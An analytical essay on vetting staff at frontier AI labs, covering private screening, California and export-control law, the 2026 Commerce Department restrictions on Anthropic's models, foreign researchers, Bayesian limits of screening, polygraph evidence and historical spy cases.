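- **Security records.** Federal vetting draws on terrorism, foreign-travel and suspicious-transaction data. A company can buy a credit report, but it cannot ask an intelligence agency whether a candidate has met a foreign officer.
- **Full criminal histories.** Biometric Update reports that FBI checks for national-security purposes give more complete histories than the checks previously used for transport workers. The government needs the person's written consent and may use the records only for authorised purposes.
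- **Polygraph tests.** Federal law bars most private employers from using them.
- **Legal force.** Knowingly lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime. Lying on a company's form will usually cost the person no more than the job.

According to Lyons, no US law requires foreign organisations to disclose their state backing or their talent programmes, so a company cannot know whether a new employee is also paid by a programme linked to the Chinese military. The company can ask, and it would have grounds to dismiss the employee if the answer turned out to be false.

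Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the attackers the standard is meant to address. They suggest that labs may need government involvement through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They leave open how a company could screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent level.

### The law on private screening

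Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates background reports on job candidates. According to Just Security, an employer that uses an outside firm's report must tell the candidate in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the result. This suggests that a lab would face fewer of these duties if its own staff did the interviews, though other state rules on privacy and automated decisions could still apply.

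Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that ICRAA in effect prevents companies from doing counterintelligence assessments, because nobody should share such an assessment with the candidate. He wants Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence.

Lyons has a point about the copy of the report. A real agent who read it would learn which of their contacts the company had noticed, and perhaps who had talked. The agent's sponsor could then prepare the next candidate better. If the report contained an informant's tip, disclosure might endanger the informant.

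The complaint is much weaker as an objection to notice and consent. Federal applicants know that the government is investigating them, because they fill in the form and sign the releases. Most of a typical report covers job dates, court records and debts, which the candidate already knows about. If federal applicants are refused access, Executive Order 12968, which governs access to classified information, entitles them to as detailed a written explanation as national security permits. A similar exception in state law would protect sources without hiding everything else.

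Just Security argues for a similar approach, in which Congress could override only the procedural requirements that cause the difficulty, and only for defined sensitive roles in AI. Alternatively, the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation. This would not necessarily help the candidate, since the lab might reject them without knowing why.

There is a good case for keeping most of the limits. Background reports contain errors, and a candidate who sees the report can point out, for example, that a bankruptcy listed in it belongs to someone with the same name. If the candidate doesn't get a copy, the lab can lose a good researcher without either side discovering the mistake. A company also has an interest in the outcome that a government adjudicator lacks. It could use a secret file to get rid of a union organiser or a troublesome safety researcher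 and call the decision a security matter.

Screening files are themselves a security risk. In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab that asks every employee to complete a private version of the SF-86, the government's security-clearance questionnaire, creates a smaller target of the same kind, because the files show who has debts, secrets or vulnerable relatives. The lab should collect only what it will use and store the files separately from ordinary personnel records.

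Discrimination is the other main concern. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and questions about foreign relatives fall most heavily on immigrants and their children. A hurried assessor may well treat a Chinese surname as a sign of risk. SEAD-4 offers some protection by directing assessors to consider the person's relationship with a foreign relative and the pressure it might create, but private companies have no duty to follow it.

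California also bars most employers from asking about criminal convictions until they have made a conditional offer. Before withdrawing the offer, they must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job, which is close to the whole-person approach. The state also restricts the use of credit reports except for posts with access to trade secrets, an exception that would cover much of a lab's research staff. These rules allow serious vetting, but they mainly prevent a lab from applying it to everybody or keeping all the results secret.

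### What AI companies do

AI companies disclose little about how they screen recruits. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Standard, so people at both companies know about the Private SF-86. We can't tell from this whether either company uses one, and Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the standard.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that labs do not publicly state their security levels. The speaker estimates that most frontier labs are finishing SL2 or working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This estimate is a poor guide to how well labs screen their staff, because a lab could screen well and still have weak computer security, or the reverse. To find out, a regulator or customer would have to ask each lab which posts it screens,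 which checks it runs and how many people start work before the results arrive.

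## Foreign nationals, export law and help from governments

Private screening works worst for people who have spent most of their lives in another country. A company in San Francisco can call a candidate's former manager in Singapore, but it can't search the police files there. US export law may also require a government licence before a foreign employee reads certain information, however much the company trusts them. In June 2026 the government used that law to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two most powerful models.

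### Deemed exports and control plans

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with possible military uses. Under these rules, as Just Security explains, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, if a Chinese engineer in California reads an employer's controlled chip designs, that counts as an export to China by the employer.

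The rule depends on legal status, which is a poor guide to loyalty. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so the rule would not have covered the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recorder in a conference room. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes the engineer as a Saudi citizen with permanent residence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and technical data about them, are stricter. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the EAR, but the ITAR also counts the earlier citizenship.

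Companies manage these rules with a technology control plan, which sets out which employees may see controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the EAR, expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades.

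Most of those organisations keep their controlled information in files, which they can label and lock. An AI lab has a harder job because a model can generate controlled information when someone asks for it. A tester who checks whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon may receive controlled technical data in the answer, which the lab cannot classify in advance. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees ask their internal models and what the models reply. The logs would deter misuse and give the lab a record if it had to report a violation, but they would not prevent the violation, because the employee would read the answer before anyone reviewed the log.

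### Passports or contacts

Under section 126.18 of the ITAR, nationality alone does not bar an employee from technical data about weapons. The employer can instead rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. An employee has such contacts if they often travel to one of those countries, stay in touch with its agents or citizens, keep up business or money ties there, or otherwise behave in a way that suggests they might pass the material on.

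The section applies to foreign organisations that the State Department has already approved to receive the material, so an American lab can't use it for its own staff in California. Just Security suggests that labs could copy the test, with a full review of contacts for people who query unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities.

The two approaches can give opposite answers. A rule based on nationality excludes a Chinese citizen who left at 17, owns nothing in China and whose parents now live in Vancouver, but admits an American who advises a company in Shenzhen and flies there every other month. A test based on contacts would treat the American as a much greater risk, which seems right, because a foreign intelligence service needs some way to reach and reward a person.

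An employer can check a passport in a minute, but it learns about most foreign contacts from the employee, and a trained agent would leave out the important ones. A test based on contacts can also become a nationality rule in practice, since anyone who phones a grandmother in Wuhan stays in touch with a Chinese citizen. An assessor has to ask who the contacts are and what they could demand of the employee, as assessors do under the SEAD-4 guidelines. The answers also change. A review when Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 could not have found job talks that reportedly began three years later.

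Even a lab that prefers the contacts test has to go by nationality in some cases. The EAR have exceptions that let labs release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The lab must apply for a licence for each person separately, enclose a résumé that officials assess for the risk of diversion, and keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. For technical data under the ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

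A lab often can't tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under. Just Security proposes keeping the affected employees out of work designed to elicit weapons-related answers, such as some biological and chemical tests, and letting them use the models for everything else. Excluding them from this small part of the lab's work seems tolerable, though some people would be excluded purely because of where they were born.

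### The licence letter of June 2026

Before the June episode, administration officials had floated a much broader restriction that would have barred foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, according to The Information, as cited by Just Security. Companies objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that President Trump issued on 2 June.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including to foreign persons it employed in the United States. Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the order as an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary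 Howard Lutnick. Officials normally use such letters to tell an exporter privately that it needs a licence to deal with specific counterparties. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the problem and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger, saying that the demonstration the company saw found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models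 could also find.

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its foreign staff lost access as well. The order treated a British safety researcher the same as a Chinese military intelligence officer, because it did not consider which foreign country a person came from, how long they had worked at Anthropic or what the company knew about them.

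More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted by Axios, that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It also exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Four days later he withdrew the June controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The licence requirement had therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

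The department's authority to do this is doubtful. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown points out that a rule about particular countries is an odd basis for a worldwide requirement. Also, controlled "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

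The order also treated the use of a model over the internet as a release of technology. BIS had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, the same reasoning could require licences for foreign employees who only develop or maintain a company's AI infrastructure.

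Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the controls before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies had not reviewed them and that Kessler said no such review was needed. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also called the controls a step towards objective standards for the whole government.

The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 mainly covers remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). It also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the 2025 rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* shows that the weights control exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in the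 most trusted group of countries, so it would have restricted foreign staff far less than the June order did. With both the control and the exemption gone, a lab has to work from the general rules on controlled technology and allow for the chance of another letter.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

Some American politicians think no vetting can make Chinese citizens safe to admit. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban them from the country's 17 national laboratories, which do nuclear, energy and AI research. ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports their argument that Chinese law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work and that the state intimidates people abroad, so even a sincere and honest person may give in to pressure. The senators also doubted that the Energy Department could vet so many people.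 It had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work at the laboratories in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents.

The first argument against excluding foreign nationals is that it could affect many researchers. Just Security cites a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which covers authors at leading AI conferences. In 2024, 38 per cent of these authors had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and 72 per cent of the AI researchers educated in China worked at American institutions.

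These figures show how much American AI depends on immigration, but they overstate how many people a ban would remove. They are based on where researchers were born and educated, while export law classifies people by their current status, and many of these researchers must by now be citizens or permanent residents. This also weakens the case for a ban, because a ban on Chinese citizens would not cover a naturalised American with parents in Shanghai, who is as vulnerable to threats against those parents as a colleague who still has a Chinese passport.

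The senators' point about numbers is also weaker for an AI company than for the national laboratories. The invented lab of 2,000 people had 100 in its two highest grades after it tightened access. Checking those 100 properly is a large job, but a much smaller one than checking 3,200.

The point about coercion is much harder to answer. A contacts test can show that someone has family within reach of a hostile state, but no interview can establish what that person would do if the police there visited their brother. An employer can limit what the person could hand over alone, for example by requiring a second person's approval to copy weights, but that would do little to protect algorithmic insights.

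Excluding people who already work at a lab is risky because an engineer who loses access after four years still knows the training methods, and now has a grievance and a reason to look for another job. China runs programmes to recruit such people, such as Qiming. A rule against hiring Chinese citizens would at least keep new people from learning the methods, though some of them would probably work for a competitor in China instead. On balance, it is better to decide access by a person's role and contacts, and to use bans only for the few tasks where the law requires them.

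Suspicion also harms the people who stay. In 2024 Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more tightly because of fears about Chinese espionage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The same report noted worries about growing xenophobia in companies that employ many people of Asian ancestry. Employees who expect their employer to suspect them anyway have less reason to report an odd approach from a stranger, and companies have few other ways to learn of such approaches.

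### The government's offer of help

A week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an order that suggested a gentler approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI. This help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and improving security at data centres.

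The memorandum commits the government to very little on vetting. Agencies had to develop partnerships by early October 2026, but they could do so without vetting anybody. The memorandum doesn't specify which employees an agency might check, what records it would search or what it would tell the company. It gives nobody a right to the help, which depends on available funds. After the June controls had ended, Just Security still discussed the help as a possible result of the memorandum.

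Companies also have reason to be careful about accepting the government's help. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Anthropic had fallen out with the administration earlier in the year over limits on military use, and Reuters reports that the government retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. A company in that position might reasonably hesitate to let the government advise it on which of its researchers to trust.

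### Four ways to divide the work

The SL5 Standard has moved towards government involvement. In the March 2026 version, Thiergart and colleagues mentioned it only as something labs might need. The SL5 Task Force's later text puts a formal government partnership first and says it gives the strongest assurance. Under such a partnership, government rules on reinvestigation would replace the standard's own timetable. The private levels remain for labs that can't or won't enter one. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists whether private vetting can be enough.

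A lab and a government could share the work in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Speed | Talent | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private vetting alone | The lab sets the pace | Open to foreign citizens, subject to export licences | The lab decides |
| Government check that returns a recommendation | Perhaps weeks, if agencies make it a priority | Open to foreign citizens, though records on them may be thin | The lab decides formally, but will rarely overrule a warning |
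| Full security clearances | About eight months for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance | Closed to nearly all foreign citizens | An agency can end someone's work by withdrawing a clearance |
| Government-run project | Slow to staff | Depends on government hiring and admission rules | The government is the employer |

Private vetting has the smallest drawbacks on all three counts but gives the least assurance. Better information from the government would still help labs do it. For example, an agency could warn a lab that a particular foreign talent programme is a front for the Chinese military, without investigating any named employee.

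With a recommendation-only check, the lab still makes the decision. But managers would treat most warnings as vetoes, because employing someone against official advice would be hard to defend if that person stole the weights. They would also tend to treat a favourable answer as proof of good character, though for a researcher who arrived from Brazil last year it may only mean that American agencies have no records on them. Judging by how quickly federal agencies make preliminary determinations, they could plausibly answer within a month for a few hundred people.

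A full clearance requires a sponsoring agency and duties that involve classified information, as Walsh and colleagues explain. A frontier model developed with private money is not classified, so a lab would first need a classified contract or a change in the law. Executive Order 12968 also restricts eligibility to US citizens, with narrow exceptions for limited access. Suppose that 35 of the invented lab's 100 most sensitive staff are foreign citizens, ten of them Chinese. A clearance requirement would remove nearly all 35. Under Just Security's approach, the lab would keep the ten Chinese employees away from weapons-related tests and decide everyone's wider access based on their contacts and conduct.

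In a government-run project, the government would investigate people, decide whether to clear them and employ them. It would have to recruit largely from outside its own ranks. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that the vast majority of American experts in AI security work outside government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring them in during a crisis. The project could admit foreigners, as the national laboratories do by the thousands, but the senators' letter shows how quickly that policy could come under attack. As a middle course, the government could pay for security without running the research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme of this kind, with personnel security as one of its five areas of work.

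For most posts, government involvement would not help enough to justify the delay. A lab could reasonably ask for official checks on its 25 custodians of the weights and on the few researchers who know most of the training recipe, and screen everyone else itself. The lab and the agency would have to agree in writing on what information the agency may keep and who hears an appeal when the agency objects to someone the lab has trusted for years.

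## How much a clean screening result proves

Vetting can only look for signs of disloyalty, so a pass is indirect evidence of loyalty. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often vetting catches disloyal people and how often it wrongly flags loyal ones. It also depends on the base rate, the share of disloyal people in the group before screening. When disloyalty is rare, most of the people flagged are loyal, and a pass only slightly strengthens the employer's existing reason to assume that someone is loyal.

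### Bayes' rule in the invented lab

Suppose four of the invented lab's 2,000 people are disloyal. The lab screens everyone with a process that flags 80 per cent of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal ones. These figures are invented.

On average, the process flags 3.2 of the four disloyal people and about 100 of the 1,996 loyal ones, or about 103 people in total. A lab that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about 31 loyal people for each disloyal one, even though the process judges 95 per cent of the staff correctly. Loyal people outnumber disloyal ones by 499 to one, so a small error rate among them produces nearly all the flags.

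The other 1,897 people pass, and on average 0.8 of them are disloyal. A cleared person's risk is therefore 0.8 divided by 1,897, or about 0.04 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for one person:

P(disloyal | pass) = (0.20 × 0.002) ÷ (0.20 × 0.002 + 0.95 × 0.998) ≈ 0.0004

The left side is the probability that someone who passed is disloyal. On the right, the first bracket is the chance that a disloyal person passes times the base rate of disloyalty. The second bracket is the chance that a person passes, loyal or not.

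A pass lowers the chance that a person is disloyal from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 2,400. But most of the lab's confidence in that person comes from the base rate, since a randomly chosen colleague who hasn't been screened has a 99.8 per cent chance of being loyal.

Small risks also add up across a team. If 50 cleared people work on the most sensitive models, the chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 2 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent for 50 unscreened people. Across the whole lab, the chance that at least one of the four disloyal people passes the screening is 59 per cent, if the process judges each of them independently.

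The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | People flagged | Share of them who are disloyal | Risk after a pass | Chance of a disloyal person in a cleared team of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 103 | 3% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 20 disloyal people, not 4 | 115 | 14% | 0.21% | 10% |
| Process catches 40%, not 80% | 101 | 2% | 0.13% | 6% |
| Process wrongly flags 1% of loyal people, not 5% | 23 | 14% | 0.04% | 2% |

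Reducing false alarms spares 80 loyal people an unpleasant inquiry, but it hardly changes how much a pass proves. A lab that mainly worries about who gets through should care more about the catch rate and the base rate, and it will have trouble measuring either.

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists 35 Americans known to have been spying or trying to spy in 1985, the peak year. The Defense Department then had 4.3 million people with clearances. Even if all 35 had been among them, the known rate would have been about 1 in 120,000. At that rate, the process in the example would flag about 7,500 people for every spy it caught.

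The true rate for an AI lab is probably higher. The 1985 count leaves out uncaught spies and covers only espionage, whereas a lab must also worry about leakers, saboteurs and people who take its methods to a start-up. Nobody knows whether the rate is as high as 1 in 500, so a lab should do the calculation with several values before relying on any of them.

A lab can reduce the harm from false alarms by investigating the people it has flagged. Suppose the follow-up also catches 80 per cent of disloyal people and condemns 5 per cent of loyal ones. It would condemn between seven and eight people, about a third of them disloyal. However, it would clear some disloyal people, so on average 1.4 of the original four would keep their access, instead of 0.8. These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but an agent with a well-rehearsed life story will probably get past both.

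### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the person is lying. Most American companies are not allowed to use one on their staff, so a lab would mainly encounter it through government clearances. It is still a useful example here because scientists have worked out how it would perform when screening a population with very few spies.

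The main review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of scientists wrote after examining the case for testing staff at the US Energy Department's laboratories. The committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four also asked the kind of general questions used in screening. One flawed field study directly examined accuracy in screening job applicants. The committee considered the research on screening too limited to support any judgement, so it had to reason from the studies of incidents.

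Those studies probably make the polygraph look better than it is. In the laboratory, volunteers had little to lose if caught lying. In the field, some examiners already knew the evidence against the person, and researchers often had no independent way to tell who had lied. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfect, at least among people not trained to beat them.

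Screening is harder for the examiner than investigating a specific incident, because the questions are broader. People know whether they took a particular file home yesterday. But if asked whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, they may wonder about a remark they made at dinner years ago, and feel they are lying even when their answer is true. With job applicants, the examiner must also infer the chance of future spying from past conduct, such as drug use.

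The committee illustrated the problem with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which was more than it thought the research would justify. An examiner can set the threshold for failure low, to catch most spies, or high, to spare loyal staff. The last column below follows from the committee's figures. Before the test, each employee has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a spy.

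| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal people who fail | Spies who pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 0.08% |

With the threshold set to avoid false alarms, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses eight spies out of ten, so a pass lowers the chance that a person is a spy by only about a fifth. The Energy Department and some other agencies ran programmes in which only a small percentage of people failed, so a pass there was presumably weak evidence too.

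The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that if an agency did use the polygraph, a failed test should only prompt a detailed investigation and never be grounds for action against the person. Doctors can screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test when they have a better one for people who test positive, but there was no such second test for spies. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine several screening methods but found no serious research on combining them.

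Defenders of the polygraph can argue that it is useful even if it doesn't detect lies. People who expect a test may decide not to apply, or not to steal anything, and people taking the test sometimes confess. The committee accepted that the polygraph probably has some value of this kind. Admissions seem the best argument for the test, because an admission is evidence however the examiner obtained it.

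The polygraph's deterrent effect depends on people believing that it works. A foreign intelligence service can tell its agents that the test is unreliable and teach them to alter their responses, so the people most likely to be deterred are amateurs. The committee considered altered responses a potentially serious threat to the test's accuracy. It also feared that managers who trusted the polygraph too much would relax their other precautions.

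Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine polygraph in October 1995. The CIA and FBI then looked into his travel and finances and arrested him in November 1996, as Herbig recounts in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). The test worked as the committee thought it should, as a reason to investigate. An employer that acts on a failed test also has to consider what the person already knows. The CIA fired Edward Lee Howard after he failed one, and he took revenge by spying and defected to the Soviet Union in 1985, according to Herbig and Wiskoff.

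### Studies of convicted spies

Researchers can also start from known spies and ask what screening could have found. PERSEREC, a research centre the US Defense Department set up in 1986 to study this and related questions, built a database of American spies from public sources. Its first report on them, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, covers 117 people. The database grew to 150 cases in a later report by Herbig and Wiskoff, and to 209 by 2015 in one by Herbig. Most of the spies were convicted, but the database includes some who defected, died or received immunity before a court could try them.

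Few of these people seem to have sought access in order to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few applicants for a clearance already intend to spy. *Espionage*, an article by Fischer for security educators, describes Project Slammer, a separate study in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted spies. None had taken a position of trust with the intention of spying. The study included only spies who agreed to talk, and prisoners may prefer to be seen as having drifted into crime, but its finding agrees with Herbig and Wiskoff's.

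The 80 per cent catch rate in the example can therefore apply only to people who are already disloyal when the lab screens them, and the screening catches none of those who turn disloyal later.

At least six of the 150 received or kept a clearance while they were already spying. James Hall, an army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet and East German services, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting explanations of how he paid for it. Herbig and Wiskoff say that vetting gathers information about a person's general reliability and was never designed to catch spies. Vetting can still stop a spy by accident. In 1990, investigators revoked the access of an army codebreaker, David Boone, because of his debts, without knowing that he had been working for the Soviet Union since 1988. The FBI did not catch him until eight years later.

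Herbig judged money to be the sole or main motive of 63 per cent of those who began spying in the 1980s, but only 37 per cent of those who began after 1990. Over the same period, the share motivated mainly by loyalty to another country or cause rose from 18 to 35 per cent. Part of the change may come from which cases the researchers counted, since the later ones include more leaks and breaches of export law. If the shift is real, checks on debt and unexplained wealth will miss more people than they used to.

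Spying careers also seem to be getting shorter. Among spies who began before 1980, 37 per cent spied for at least five years. Among those who began after 1990, only 18 per cent lasted that long, and 28 per cent were stopped before they had passed on anything. Herbig finds the trend heartening, but some of it must come from the way the data accumulate. The figures would include someone who began in 2008 and was caught by the FBI within a month, but not someone who began that year and was still spying undetected in 2015. Marta Velazquez began working for Cuba in 1983 and was indicted in the US in 2004, but her case did not become public until 2013.

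The database also includes many people whom vetting would never have covered. Of those who began spying after 1990, 43 per cent held no clearance at the time. Across the whole period, 62 people had no clearance, and about a third of them relied on an accomplice with access. Gwendolyn Myers, for instance, typed up the notes that her husband brought home from the State Department. A lab may likewise screen a researcher thoroughly and know almost nothing about the person the researcher lives with.

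Of the 150 spies, 80 per cent showed at least one kind of conduct or circumstance that concerns adjudicators. Foreign attachments were the most common, at 44 per cent, followed by debts that made them willing to sell information, at 39 per cent. Heavy drinking and illegal drug use were each present in 27 per cent. But nobody knows how many loyal colleagues had the same problems. If one loyal person in five did, flagging everyone with such a problem in the lab of 2,000 would pick out about 402 people, of whom three would be disloyal.

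Personal crises raise the same difficulty. About 27 per cent of the spies had gone through one, such as a divorce or a death in the family, shortly before they began spying. But Herbig and Wiskoff point out that most people have some upset of this sort in any eight-month period. The spies also had no single personality type to look for. The psychologists on Project Slammer kept meeting two nearly opposite types, one domineering and manipulative, the other passive and easily led.

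A sample of caught spies, like any list of known insiders, also can't show how many spies remain uncaught or how they differ from those who were caught. Changes in prosecution policy and new laws partly explain why the number of public cases tripled in the 1980s. Much of the data came from newspapers, which reported the lives of famous spies in far more depth than those of obscure ones. The studies are therefore useful for identifying ways screening can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

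### Missed signs, passed tests and ideology

Aldrich Ames passed a polygraph when he joined the CIA in 1962, and a background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes his later conduct and how the CIA handled it. Security staff recorded his drunkenness at two office Christmas parties, apparently without telling his managers. He left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train in 1976 and left top secret equipment unsecured in 1980. In Mexico he drank so much that a supervisor asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. He had one counselling session, and the medical office never saw the security file.

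In February 1983, a routine background investigation described Aldrich Ames as a social drinker who could become a bit too enthusiastic. That September, the CIA put him in charge of a branch that handled counterintelligence for Soviet operations. He began spying in April 1985, betrayed virtually every Soviet agent he knew of, and continued for nearly nine years.

In 1983, the signs that look obvious now pointed to a careless man with a drinking problem, and Ames had not yet spied for anyone. He later said that colleagues had much worse problems with alcohol. If so, his drinking did little to set him apart. Buying a $540,000 house with cash on a salary of less than $70,000 was a far stronger sign, because hardly any honest colleague could have done the same. Ames explained that his wife's family had money, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards* suggests that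 nobody checked this for some time. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the CIA and FBI began a joint investigation in 1991 with Ames at the top of a list of 29 employees, but waited ten months to ask for financial records.

Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. The Senate committee found that some of his responses had appeared deceptive, so the examiners as well as the machine may have been at fault. The second pass may have added little evidence of his loyalty, because whatever got him through the first test, whether composure or a lenient examiner, could easily have helped him again. If the tests had been independent and each had caught 80 per cent of spies, a spy would have had only a 4 per cent chance of passing both.

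Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). In March 1985 she travelled to Cuba on a false passport for training that included practice polygraphs, according to Herbig. She joined the Defense Intelligence Agency the same year and spied there for 16 years, becoming its top analyst on Cuba and receiving an intelligence award. She reportedly passed at least one polygraph while there, though the source for this, Maschke (2001), is a post on a website that campaigns against polygraphs.

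Montes is an exception to the finding that spies turn after they join, since she was a Cuban agent before she reached the agency. Her motive would also have been hard for an assessor to detect. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General titled its account of her recruitment "Moral Imperatives Justify Treason". Gwendolyn Myers's husband, Kendall, likewise went to work at the State Department after a Cuban official had told him to find a job with access to secrets. He obtained a Top Secret clearance and spied for three decades without payment because he believed in the Cuban revolution. A credit check would not have revealed that belief, and it would not reveal an AI researcher's sincere belief that everyone should have the model weights.

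Ideology sometimes leaves evidence that screening could find. When James Clark applied for a clearance as a government contractor in 1986, he had belonged to radical and Communist groups for 20 years and had been spying for ten. He lied about the groups on the form and received a Secret clearance. An investigator who had talked to a few of his old friends might well have learned the truth.

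## Judging whether a person could build or run a system

A person's means look easier to check than their loyalty, since money and company shares leave records. Hardly anyone has everything it takes to build or run a system (weights or a method, compute, money, skilled people, data and time), but most kinds of misuse don't require all of it. Whether someone "has the means" therefore depends on what the assessor imagines them doing. It works better to ask separately whether the person could run stolen weights, train a new model from a stolen method, or pass either one to a sponsor.

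| Task | What is scarce | Evidence that a person may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Run stolen weights | The weights themselves | The lab's own access records; a person's finances show almost nothing |
| Train a model from a stolen method | Compute on a large scale, and the money for it; also data and experienced engineers | Financial disclosure, shareholdings, outside posts, company registrations, large cloud contracts |
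| Pass material to a sponsor | A willing sponsor and a safe way to reach one | Outside posts, business contacts and job offers, mostly as the person reports them |

### Running stolen weights

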